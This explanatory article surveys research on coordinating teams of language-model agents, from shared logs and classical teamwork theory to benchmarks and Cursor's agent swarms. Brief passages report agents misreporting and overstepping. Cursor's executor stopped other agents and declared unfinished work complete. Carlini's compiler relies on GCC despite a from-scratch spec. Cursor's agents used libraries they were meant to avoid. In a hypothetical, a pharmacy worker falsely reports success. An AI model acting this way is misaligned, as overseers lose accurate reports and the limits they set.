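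In one run, four agents were designing an optical device, and two of them independently began adjusting the same five measurements. One saw the other's claim in the shared record, stopped its search and went back to refining a different part of the design. With a central planner, the duplication might have gone unnoticed until both workers reported back.

DeLM's agents share the progress record, but each agent also receives the goal, which is the original task in full. Under their instructions, this task "remains authoritative", and descriptions in the queue divide the work but cannot replace or weaken its requirements. Before submitting a solution, an agent must work out the necessary checks from the original task, and it may reuse other agents' test results only where they apply to its own final version. It must also read the log and deal with any reported failure that affects its solution.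 Agents may not create separate tasks for testing or review, so none can leave the checking to another agent.

### DeLM's results

Mao and colleagues tested DeLM on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work in a live command-line environment, and ten long software engineering tasks from DeepSWE v1.1. They used GPT-6 Astra with Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code. For comparison, they ran each product as a single agent and again with its own subagents as workers. They also ran AOrchestra, a research system with a central planner. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, its standard deviation, and the average time per task. Each DeLM agent submits a solution, and the researchers scored each solution separately.

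| | Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench, Opus 5.5 | DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra | DeepSWE, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 71.7% ± 11.6, 27 min | 81.7% ± 2.9, 131 min | 88.3% ± 2.9, 17 min | 71.7% ± 2.9, 50 min |
| With subagents | 71.7% ± 11.7, 20 min | 80.0% ± 5.0, 139 min | 90.0% ± 0.0, 16 min | 50.0% ± 10.0, 57 min |
| AOrchestra | 70.0% ± 5.0, 26 min | 76.7% ± 5.8, 157 min | 83.3% ± 7.6, 18 min | 73.3% ± 5.8, 47 min |
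| DeLM, two agents | 85.0% ± 13.2, 17 min | 93.3% ± 3.3, 65 min | 98.3% ± 2.9, 13 min | 88.3% ± 2.9, 33 min |
| DeLM, four agents | 81.7% ± 12.3, 13 min | 89.2% ± 5.2, 53 min | 90.0% ± 10.0, 12 min | 90.8% ± 8.8, 32 min |

With two agents, DeLM was faster and more accurate on average than every alternative in all four settings. With Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench, it was also cheaper than a single agent, at $17.91 per task instead of $20.31. In the other settings, it cost the same or more. Four agents with GPT-6 Astra cost $30.87 per DeepSWE task, over three times as much as one agent.

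The samples are small, with only three runs of ten tasks, so a single task accounts for ten percentage points in any run. For GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, the standard deviations are about as large as DeLM's lead, so much of that lead could be due to chance. The result for Opus 5.5 on the same tasks is more reliable. Mao and colleagues chose tasks that took a single Codex agent at least 10 minutes on DeepSWE, and between 15 minutes and an hour on Terminal-Bench. They left out shorter tasks because one agent often finishes those before coordination can help. The results therefore apply to jobs of moderate length and don't show how well a log would work over several days.

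Four agents were less accurate than two in three of the four settings. Mao and colleagues attribute this to each agent in a larger team building less of its own submission and taking more parts from others, which creates more chances for the parts to clash and lets one faulty component spoil several submissions. Larger teams did better on ProgramBench, where agents try to rebuild an existing program and can keep improving it until time runs out. After two hours rebuilding pandoc, a single agent's version passed 30.1% of the tests, compared with 38.3% for two agents and 50.0% for four. But the ProgramBench test covered only two programs.

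### Where the time went

Mao and colleagues argue that central planning is slow because one agent has to wait for the others. In their example, the task was to build the processor, graphics and sound of an old games console. With Opus 5.5 and Claude Code's own subagents, the main agent spent 73% of its time waiting for work it had delegated. Four DeLM agents spent 2% of their time waiting and finished 5.5 times faster. This was only one task, and the average speed-up on Terminal-Bench was much smaller.

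Some of the central systems' failures came from a limit on how long the main agent could wait for subagents. Claude Code's accuracy on DeepSWE fell from 71.7% to 50.0% when it used subagents. Most of its failed runs ended with an empty submission or ran out of time. In many of them, the main agent was holding back the final version while it waited for subagents, and Claude Code shuts down after ten minutes of waiting. A longer limit might have let some of these runs succeed without changing who held the goal. The subagent versions also received only a one-sentence instruction to use subagents, while DeLM's agents had several pages of guidance on how to coordinate.

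DeLM's speed-up on Terminal-Bench depended almost entirely on having its features together. Mao and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the two-agent version. The full version was 1.54 times as fast as a single agent with GPT-6 Astra and 2.02 times as fast with Opus 5.5. When agents could not see what their peers were working on, these figures fell to 0.87 and 0.82, so two agents were slower than one. The figures were 0.98 and 0.93 when agents could share results only after finishing a whole task, and 1.09 and 1.03 when direct messages replaced the log.

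Accuracy depended much less on these features. Removing any one of them, including the log itself, lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, while the full system led a single agent by about 12 or 13 points. The remaining features may have made up for the missing one. Or the lead may have come from DeLM's instructions, which include general engineering advice, such as looking for a cheap test before starting an expensive search, and rules about checking work against the original task. The experiment does not separate these explanations. It gives good evidence that a shared record saves time on such tasks, and weaker evidence that it makes the solutions correct.

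The log was cheap to keep. It averaged less than 15,000 tokens at the end of a task, and reading it accounted for 2% to 18% of the total cost, depending on the model and the number of agents. Agents also used it to keep up with each other's changes. In 80% of the 720 agent histories that Mao and colleagues examined, an agent copied a file from a peer and later fetched a revised version. The log is less suited to exact counting over large datasets. On a test of that kind, DeLM scored 53.3%, while a system that stored its input as data and analysed it with code scored 56.0%. Combining the two raised the score to 64.0%.

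### A constraint that stayed in the log

One task in SWE-bench Verified, an earlier test bank, was to speed up searches in the administration pages of Django, a widely used tool for building websites. The obvious method is to merge several search filters into one, but this gives wrong results for some kinds of data. In AOrchestra, a worker discovered this constraint and reported it to the main agent, which reopened the question and treated the constraint as a trade-off that was acceptable in many cases. The run failed. In DeLM, one agent recorded the unsafe case as a FAIL entry and added a FACT entry that explained how to recognise it. A second agent read both entries and merged the filters only where it was safe.

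Mao and colleagues selected this example to illustrate an advantage of DeLM, so it isn't evidence of how often such losses occur. But the loss can happen even when a worker does its job and reports the problem. Here, the constraint passed through one agent that could reinterpret it, and no other agent saw the original wording. An entry in a log that nobody can edit is safer from such reinterpretation, if the agents that need it read it and take it seriously.

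The agents in the Django case discovered the constraint during the work. A constraint from the user, however, is in the task that each DeLM agent receives at the start, which protects it from a careless summary in the queue. But any change to the goal has to reach every agent's copy, and DeLM's instructions include no procedure for passing changes on to agents already at work.

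## Can every agent carry its own copy of the goal?

DeLM gives each agent the full original task but keeps the record of progress in a common log. A design can go further and drop both the planner and the log. Each agent then keeps its own record of the goal and the team's progress, and learns the rest from messages. Giving every agent the same text is easy, but it is harder to say what else must be true for them to count as pursuing one goal together.

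AI theorists worked on this question around 1990. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) asked what makes drivers in a convoy a team. Drivers in ordinary traffic also act at the same time, and they coordinate through signs and rules of the road, but nobody would call them a team.

### The joint persistent goal

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, imagine driver A leading driver B home until B knows the way. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does. If A realises he doesn't know where B lives, nothing in this arrangement stops him from speeding away. If B recognises the road, he can pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling A. The convoy can also break up through a misunderstanding, if A makes a turn and B wrongly concludes that A is lost and makes other plans for getting home.

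Levesque and colleagues' remedy is the joint persistent goal. It relies on mutual belief, which means that both agents believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. Two agents have a joint persistent goal to achieve p, for a reason q, when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
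3. They continue to mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds.

An agent has p as a weak goal if it is in one of these situations:

- It does not believe that p is true yet, and it wants p to become true.
- It believes that p is true, and it wants this to become mutual belief.
- It believes that p can never be true, and it wants this to become mutual belief.

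The third condition uses a weak goal because a simpler definition fails. That definition would require both agents to keep wanting p itself until they mutually believed that it was achieved or impossible. An agent that privately discovered that p was impossible would break this requirement, because it would have to stop wanting p at once, before the other knew. With the weak goal, each agent can assume only that the other is either still working on p or trying to report that the work is over.

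The duty to tell the others comes from the second and third situations. In the 1990 version, an agent that learns that the reason, q, has lapsed does not have to tell the others. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) adds this case, so an agent must also report that the goal has become irrelevant. An agent is not allowed to give up the goal merely because it suspects that its partner has.

### The pharmacy without the duty to tell

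Suppose three workers are speeding up the pharmacy's pages without a planner. Each has the whole goal statement, including the 2-second target, the budget and the allergy warning. One worker measures a load time of 1.9 seconds with the warning in place, and stops. The others don't know this, so they keep spending the budget and changing pages that already meet the target.

In a worse version, the second worker finds that the allergy lookup alone takes 2.1 seconds and that the budget doesn't cover a faster database. The goal is impossible as stated, so this worker also stops. The third worker sees that its colleague is idle, assumes the job is done, and reports success to the manager. In another version, the manager tells only one worker that the pharmacy is about to replace the whole website, and the other two keep improving pages that nobody will use.

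The three copies of the goal statement stay identical, but the workers come to believe different things about the goal's status, even though each acted reasonably given what it knew. Under the duty to tell, the second worker would message both colleagues about its discovery, and they could take silence to mean that work was continuing.

Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach the correct mutual belief, but real agents sometimes can't. If messages can go missing, a sender needs a confirmation, the receiver needs to know that the confirmation arrived, and so on. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) show by example that agents can act jointly without full mutual belief. They propose a weaker condition that ties each agent's belief to the moment when it acts, which is closer to something an engineer could check.

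### A plan that no member knows in full

Agents that are jointly committed to a goal can still interfere with each other. One agent working on a pharmacy's website might move the customer reviews to the bottom of the page so that they load last, while another merges them into the product description to reduce the number of requests. Either method might work alone, but each would undo the other.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans, which Tambe summarises, requires a group to agree on a recipe, a set of actions that together achieve the goal. In a full SharedPlan, all members intend that the group succeed and mutually believe in the same recipe. For each step, some member or subgroup has a complete plan. The other members believe that this member or subgroup has a method and intend that it succeed, but they need not know the method. A group can therefore have a complete plan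 that no member knows in full. Usually a group has only a partial SharedPlan, with some steps unspecified or unassigned, and its members communicate to fill the gaps.

This reduces how much each agent has to carry. The worker that handles images needs the goal statement and the agreed list of steps. It needs to know how another worker stores copies of pages only if that method affects the images.

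### STEAM and the price of keeping everyone informed

Tambe used these ideas to build STEAM, a set of 283 general rules for teamwork, and tested it mainly on simulated helicopter pilots in a military training system. His earlier pilots had used coordination rules written for particular situations, and those rules failed whenever something unforeseen happened. One commander ended an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. On another mission, the scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.

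Under STEAM, pilots follow a short protocol before each joint activity. The team leader broadcasts a request, the others confirm in turn, and nobody starts until all have confirmed. The pilots have no shared memory. Each keeps its own copy of the team's state, which records the team's mutual beliefs, and may change it only as part of a joint activity. When a pilot learns something that ends the activity and isn't yet in the team's state, it broadcasts the news along with any details the next activity needs. For example, a pilot that sees an enemy tank reports the tank's position so that the whole company can avoid it.

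STEAM also records how the team's success depends on its members. Some activities need every role filled, while others need only one member to succeed. If an essential role is empty, the agents look for a capable teammate whose current role is not essential, and the replacement tells everyone about the change. When the orders did not name a scout, another subteam took on the scouting. When a scout crashed and nobody could replace it, the company recognised that the mission had failed and returned to base.

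Telling everyone everything was too expensive. STEAM's agents send a message only if

τ × M > C

where τ is the probability that teammates don't already know the fact, M is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and C is the cost of the message. In good visibility, pilots did not report reaching points on their route, because the others could see this for themselves. They did report enemy tanks, since even a small chance that a teammate had missed one was too dangerous.

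Tambe compared this with a team that always communicated, which exchanged 10 to 20 times as many messages to do the same job. With more than six or seven members in that team, the simulation could not run in real time on the available computer. A third team communicated very little and got stuck on the way to its battle position.

In STEAM, each agent carries its own copy of the goal, but a leader proposes each joint activity, and an agent that disagrees follows the leader's choice. Tambe left negotiation between agents to later research.

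### Bidding for part of the goal

Reid Smith's Contract Net protocol, published in 1980, distributes task assignment among the agents but gives each one much less of the goal. An agent with a task to pass on becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the requirements for bidders, the information a bid should include and a deadline. Suitable agents send bids, and the manager awards the task to one of them. The winner, called the contractor, receives the full specification, does the work and reports the result. It can also divide the task and announce the parts itself, so an agent may be a contractor for one task and a manager for another.

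A bidder therefore sees only enough of the goal to judge whether it can do the task. The winner sees the goal of that task, and the manager keeps the purpose behind it. In the pharmacy, a manager could announce the task of making the allergy lookup faster. If the specification didn't say that the warning must cover every allergy on the customer's file, the winner could meet the specification by checking only the ten most common allergies.

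### A C compiler without a planner

Most language-model agents work from a prompt, without formal rules of commitment. Carlini's experiment of February 2026 showed how much a team of agents could do with little more than that. He ran each of his 16 agents in a loop of sessions. Every session started with no memory of earlier ones and with the same prompt, which contained the problem and instructions for the agent to break it into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result was perfect.

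There was no planner, and agents could not message each other. They shared their code and notes through Git, a program that combines changes from many contributors. To claim a task, an agent put a small text file, called a lock, in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its own, uploaded the result and removed its lock. Agents usually picked the next most obvious problem, but Carlini gave a few of them special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

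The test suite largely took the place of a plan. Each failing test was a task an agent could take on without consulting anyone, and a pass showed that the task was finished. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and their feedback, because agents with faulty tests would solve the wrong problem. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

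This worked until the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. With hundreds of independent tests, they could each start in a different place, but the kernel was one large task. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. They had a common goal but no agreed recipe, the problem SharedPlans was meant to solve.

Carlini got the agents making progress again without appointing a planner. He used GCC, an established compiler, to build a random majority of the kernel's files, and the agents' compiler to build the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files their compiler had built. If it failed, they could narrow the search by giving some of those files to GCC. This let different agents look for different bugs in different files. After two weeks and just under $20,000, the team had a compiler that could build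 a working Linux kernel and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

The agents' compiler did not fully meet the specification, which called for a compiler written from scratch with no dependencies. It calls GCC for the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because Linux limits the code for that stage to 32 kilobytes and the agents' version took up over 60.

### Agreeing by messages alone

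Carlini's agents could coordinate through the code. Several benchmarks remove this help and test whether agents can agree or combine information by talking alone. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer its own number. Every round, all agents proposed a number, read the others' proposals and voted on whether to stop. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. In most of the failed runs, the group never settled on any number.

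Both models were small. The larger succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Stronger models had already done better on an easier version in Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), *AgentsNet*, where each agent could message only its neighbours in a network. Groups of up to 16 Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents always agreed on a choice between 0 and 1, but they solved only 40% of the problems in which they had to choose a minimal set of coordinators so that every link in the network involved at least one. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy they had never mentioned to their neighbours. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model tested with 100 agents, solved almost nothing at that size.

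Agents need little information to agree on a number. In *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each agent held one part of a dataset and had to give the answer for the whole. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent could collect everyone's results. In the middle group, agents mainly needed information from their neighbours. In the hardest tasks, such as sorting the whole dataset, every agent might need information from every other. The table shows the success rate of DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of three open models, by team size.

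| | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting results | 85.0% | 68.7% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Exchange with neighbours | 61.7% | 28.3% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Exchange among all agents | 36.2% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Larger teams also had more data to process, so communication doesn't explain all of the decline. Liu and colleagues checked this by giving all the data to a single agent running another model, GPT-OSS-120B. With the amount of data meant for 50 agents, it solved 26.7% of the hardest tasks, while the team of 50 solved none. Agents often submitted answers too early, in one case after hearing from only 28 of 100 agents. In other runs, they had all the data but combined it incorrectly.

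What the agents tell each other matters too. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of two agents checking an order, one of which knows what type of connector the customer ordered and the other what type arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can only report a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Exchanging these estimates tells them nothing new, but exchanging the types shows them whether the order is right. In a test on such problems, combining the agents' estimates gave 44 correct answers out of 60, and passing on the facts gave 60. Two pharmacy workers who each report that they are "on track" may have the same problem if one has used 1.2 seconds of the load time and the other 1.1.

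All these benchmarks use artificial tasks, and most of the models tested were weak by the standards of late 2026. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested newer models on more realistic work. In one setting, four agents each tried to get a different user's bug fix into a software release, but they shared testing machines and didn't have time for all four fixes. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for one agent that served all the users. The agents in these teams were deliberately given no shared goal, and they rarely put the most valuable fixes first.

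Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a team lead to announce which fix to drop. The team reached 97%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. The order gave them a shared way to settle conflicts between their tasks, which they had lacked before.

A copy of the goal is less effective when it doesn't make clear who should act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling every programming agent it was responsible for the safety of a whole medical system did not reliably make the team as safe as a single agent. The team did reach that level of safety when it had a named safety lead with a written safety document.

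### Losing an agent and updating the copies

If every agent has its own copy of the goal, the goal survives when one agent fails. Carlini once saw an agent accidentally shut down its own loop. If a planner did this, its workers would stop receiving tasks, but in a team like his the other agents would still have the whole goal. They would need to notice that the agent was gone, because its lock would still keep them from taking its task.

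Paliskara and colleagues studied a simulated clinic in which each caller had a separate agent, and the harness permanently retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. With one model, GPT-5.6-terra, 75 calls to retired agents went unanswered in teams that could not send messages, because nobody took over. At least 63 urgent patients were among the callers, and none of them got an appointment in time. STEAM avoids this with explicit rules for noticing and filling an empty role. Giving each agent a copy of the goal does not by itself supply those rules.

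A centralised design is also not always more fragile. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) compares centralised and decentralised teams of agents that defend a perimeter against intruders in a simulation. Losing messages at random changed each team's breach rate by at most 2 percentage points.

An agent that stays in the team and misleads it can do more damage than one that disappears. Berdoz and colleagues found that even one disruptive agent sharply reduced agreement, mostly by preventing the others from settling. In classical theory, agreement is possible if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, but *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that language-model agents can fail to agree even when the faulty share is well below a third. Adding a classical filter, which uses a fixed procedure to discard extreme proposals, restored agreement when all agents could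 communicate directly, but it also moved part of the decision from the agents into the harness.

The more often separate copies change, the more work they take to maintain. A goal statement that stays the same for the whole job is easy to copy. Progress changes all the time, and STEAM needed a rule to limit messages about it. Carlini's agents and DeLM's avoid much of this work by keeping the progress record in one place.

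Changes to the goal itself are rarer but more serious, because an agent that misses one can break a new constraint while following its own copy exactly. With 100 agents, the pharmacy's manager would need 100 confirmations to be sure every copy was current. If the goal were kept in a common store with a version number, the harness could check that each agent had the latest version before accepting that agent's changes.

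## Which design does better when they are compared?

It takes effort to keep 100 copies of a goal up to date, to run every decision through a planner, or to maintain a common log. The experiments described so far don't settle which is most worth the effort, because most researchers tested their own design on tasks that suited it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs under the same conditions. The team, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has since expanded the study to 260 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one benchmark.

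### Five designs on six benchmarks

The baseline was a single agent, and the four other designs each had three worker agents. In the independent design, the workers had no contact, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. The centralised design added a planner that divided the task and checked the workers' results, for up to five rounds. In the decentralised design, the workers debated for three rounds to reach a consensus. The hybrid design combined a planner with direct messages between workers.

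Kim and colleagues did not test a shared record. They argued that classical blackboards depend on structured messages, which limits their use with agents that write ordinary prose. The study therefore covers only two of the three designs for the pharmacy and provides no evidence about systems like DeLM.

All the systems had the same tools and prompts, and a team could take no more steps in total than a single agent. Each attempt used about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, so each agent in a team had far fewer tokens to reason with than an agent working alone. The nine models, which went up to GPT-5, are now old.

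The table shows the single agent's average success rate on five of the benchmarks, and the relative change with each type of team.

| | Single agent | Independent | Central planner | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
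| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The 80.8% gain on finance questions was a rise in the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored 34.4%. A team with a central planner scored about a fifth lower, while independent agents scored slightly higher. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

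The agents' logs suggest why the results for finance and Minecraft differed so much. Agents can research the parts of a question about a merger separately, so one worker read the news and regulatory coverage, another read the company's official filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The planner then combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and covered less.

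To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks onto a grid and presses a button. The planner still divided this task among three workers. One looked up the recipe, which takes an instant, and another checked an inventory that all three could already see. Only the third did necessary work, and the messages between the workers used up a budget that the single agent could spend on thinking.

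### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula to predict a system's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's score on the task, and measures of coordination such as how many messages the agents exchanged. In this formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate in standardised units. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, more agents should help, and above it they should do harm, because there is less left to gain and the cost of coordination stays the same.

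The rule is easy to use because a developer only has to test one agent, but its statistical basis is weaker than its precision suggests. The 0.040 is indistinguishable from zero, so the true crossing point could be far from 45%. The 0.236 was no longer significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark. They call the ceiling their most robust finding, but the main term that passed this check shows only that teams score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher.

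The full formula has a cross-validated R-squared of 0.373, meaning it explains about 37% of the variation in results left out when it was fitted. A much simpler version, which uses only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reaches 0.360, so measuring coordination added very little. Kim and colleagues had more success predicting which design would do best, and were right for 87% of held-out configurations. However, when they tried three newer models on web research, the formula predicted that the hybrid design would do best with all three, and it did not do best with any of them.

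In another check, the ceiling correctly indicated whether a team would help in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark. Each pairing had only 20 tasks, and the team's score was the highest among the four designs. A developer who has to choose one design in advance would probably do worse.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule in customer service, where a simulated customer reveals information gradually and may ask for things that company policy forbids. Their multi-agent team had a planner that talked to the customer and kept two ledgers like Magentic-One's, a worker that operated the database, and an adviser on policy. Over about 7,950 conversations, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid pairings of a model with a type of business, and tied in the other. In the two pairings where the rule predicted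 a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, and used 5.5 times as many tokens.

This is strong evidence against Yang and Shi's particular team of agents and weaker evidence against central planning. The planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when it ordered changes to the database, the worker carried out only about a quarter of those orders exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the full experiment with it. The one tie, in a pairing close to 45%, also became a 10-point win for the team when a different model played the customer.

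### How errors add up

Kim and colleagues report error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for the decentralised design, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for a central planner. These factors can't be multiples of a single agent's failure rate, because a single agent already failed about half the tasks.

These factors are trace-level estimates, which Kim and colleagues derived from the tokens in the agents' logs to measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. They also report a task-level factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The average success rates in the study imply about 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for a central planner. The two designs rank in the same order as on the trace-level factor, but the difference between them is far smaller. The trace-level factor did not significantly predict success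 once the formula included the other measures.

A simple model shows more clearly what a checker can contribute. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, considers n workers who each make an error with probability p, where a single surviving error spoils the whole result. The chance of failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose ten workers each rework a tenth of the pharmacy's product pages, and each has a 5% chance of breaking the allergy warning somewhere. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a checker catches a share d of the errors, the formula becomes

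1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With a checker that catches three quarters of errors, each worker's chance of an uncaught error falls to 1.25%, and the chance of a broken warning somewhere on the site falls to about 12%.

The same arithmetic applies to one agent doing all ten shares at the same error rate, so it supports checking but isn't an argument against teams. It also assumes that the errors are independent. If the planner left out the allergy warning, all ten workers could violate it, and a checker with the same instructions would have no reason to object. The failure rate would then depend on how often the planner forgets, not on the number of workers. Banu warns against reading 17.2 and 4.4 as values for this model. Independent teams in Kim and colleagues' study had three agents, and in the model three workers can at most triple the risk.

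### What the single agent is allowed to spend

As with Anthropic's research system, part of a team's advantage may come from the extra computing it uses. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a model that answered once, but 53 of those advantages disappeared when the model could answer several times and take a vote. In data from Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers without any discussion 74.7%.

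Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela argue on theoretical grounds that a message cannot contain more information about the answer than the context it came from, and usually contains less, so an agent that makes perfect use of its context should not need other agents. The argument weakens as the context grows and the agent starts to overlook things in it, which is when Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive.

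Not everyone agrees that the designs should get equal computing. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) holds the model, tools and prompts constant but lets each design use as many tokens as it needs, since passing information along is part of how the design works. Both approaches are reasonable, but they suit different needs. A manager with a fixed budget needs the equal comparison, while one who wants the best website by Friday may not mind paying for the extra tokens.

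*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested OpenAI's Codex on building whole programs, either alone or with permission to use subagents. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

The gain was larger on hard tasks, and Lyu and colleagues found the cause of some of it there. On atlas, a task to rebuild a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its program passed 47% of the hidden tests, while a team reached 77%. The researchers then told a single agent to study the original program's behaviour before writing any code, and to check its own version against that behaviour before finishing. It reached 75%, so most of the team's advantage on this task had come from more thorough checking,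 which a single agent could also do. With the later GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent reached 88% without the extra instruction, and subagents added only 2 points.

Subagents also start with an empty context. In runs of up to 20 hours, single agents that periodically started a new session made faster early progress than those that continued the same conversation. The agents that continued the same conversation tended to keep making small changes to the same code.

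*AgentRadio* (2026) gives the best evidence that a team's advantage can come from more than a bigger budget. Four Claude Opus 4.6 agents that stayed aware of one another's work solved 62.1% of a set of long tasks, at $19.45 per task. Six independent attempts by a single agent cost nearly as much and scored 37.9%, even when only the best of the six was counted. Agents that divided the work without this awareness scored about the same as the six attempts, for less than a third of the price. Dividing the work saved money, but most of the improvement in score came from how the agents shared information.

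### Cursor's search for a design

Experiments like these run for minutes or hours. Cursor has tried several designs on much longer jobs and has written unusually openly about what failed. Lin published a first account in January 2026. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, published that February, describes the designs tried between the first attempt and the one that ran for a week.

Cursor started with equal agents and a shared file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice. An agent had to lock the file before writing so that two couldn't write at once. Agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it or wrote without it, and 20 agents got through only as much work as one to three would have. Cursor then let agents write without a lock, rejecting a change if the file had altered since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting,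 but with no agent responsible for the whole browser, agents chose small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts.

The next design gave each agent a role. A planner set out the approach, an executor was responsible for carrying it out and handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to run another. The agents now made progress on hard problems, but each round had to wait for its slowest worker. The plan was also fixed at the start of each round, so an agent heading in the wrong direction could continue until the next round.

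Cursor therefore merged the planner into the executor, which could now change the plan at any time, and removed the judge. This single continuous executor had to plan, explore, assign tasks, check on workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the project was finished. It began to go to sleep at random, stop other agents, do the work itself, and announce that the job was complete when it wasn't. Lin concluded that the executor had too many roles at once.

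The February design split the executor's job by scope. A root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and writes no code. When part of the project is large enough, the root planner creates another planner that is fully responsible for that part and can create further planners itself. Each worker takes individual tasks, works in its own copy of the code, and has no information about the larger system. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a handoff with its results, any concerns, and any departures from the plan. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked all the work before it entered the project, but removed it because it became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers.

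This system built the browser, making about 1,000 commits (saved changes to the code) an hour at its peak. Cursor had decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors, because when every commit had to be correct, single typing mistakes brought the whole system to a halt. emsh.cat's *cursor implied success without evidence* (2026) reported finding no commit that compiled cleanly. Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) describes how a programmer annoyed by the publicity then spent three days directing one Codex agent to build a browser. It displayed web pages using 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's. The two browsers had different aims, and a person guided the work on the smaller one throughout, but the comparison shows that the amount of code is a poor measure of progress.

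Some of the browser's faults came from the instructions. Cursor had asked for a browser built from scratch, but the agents used existing libraries for parts they could have written. Cursor fixed this in a later run by listing the forbidden libraries. It also told the agents to implement the web's technical standards without saying which features mattered, so they worked in depth on features that hardly anyone uses.

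### Planners bound by shared documents

With recursive planners, every part of the project had an owner, but two owners could still disagree. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes pairs of planners that built the same component in different ways because neither knew about the other. Other planners knew about each other and kept undoing each other's changes.

Cursor's response combined central planning with a shared record. Each planner remains responsible for its part of the project. Planners must make design decisions themselves and must not let two parts of the project decide the same question. Agents record these decisions in shared design documents, where other planners can find them, and code that relies on a decision contains an automatically checked reference to the document. If two documents contradict each other, an agent called a reconciler merges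 them, and the result reaches the dependent code through these references.

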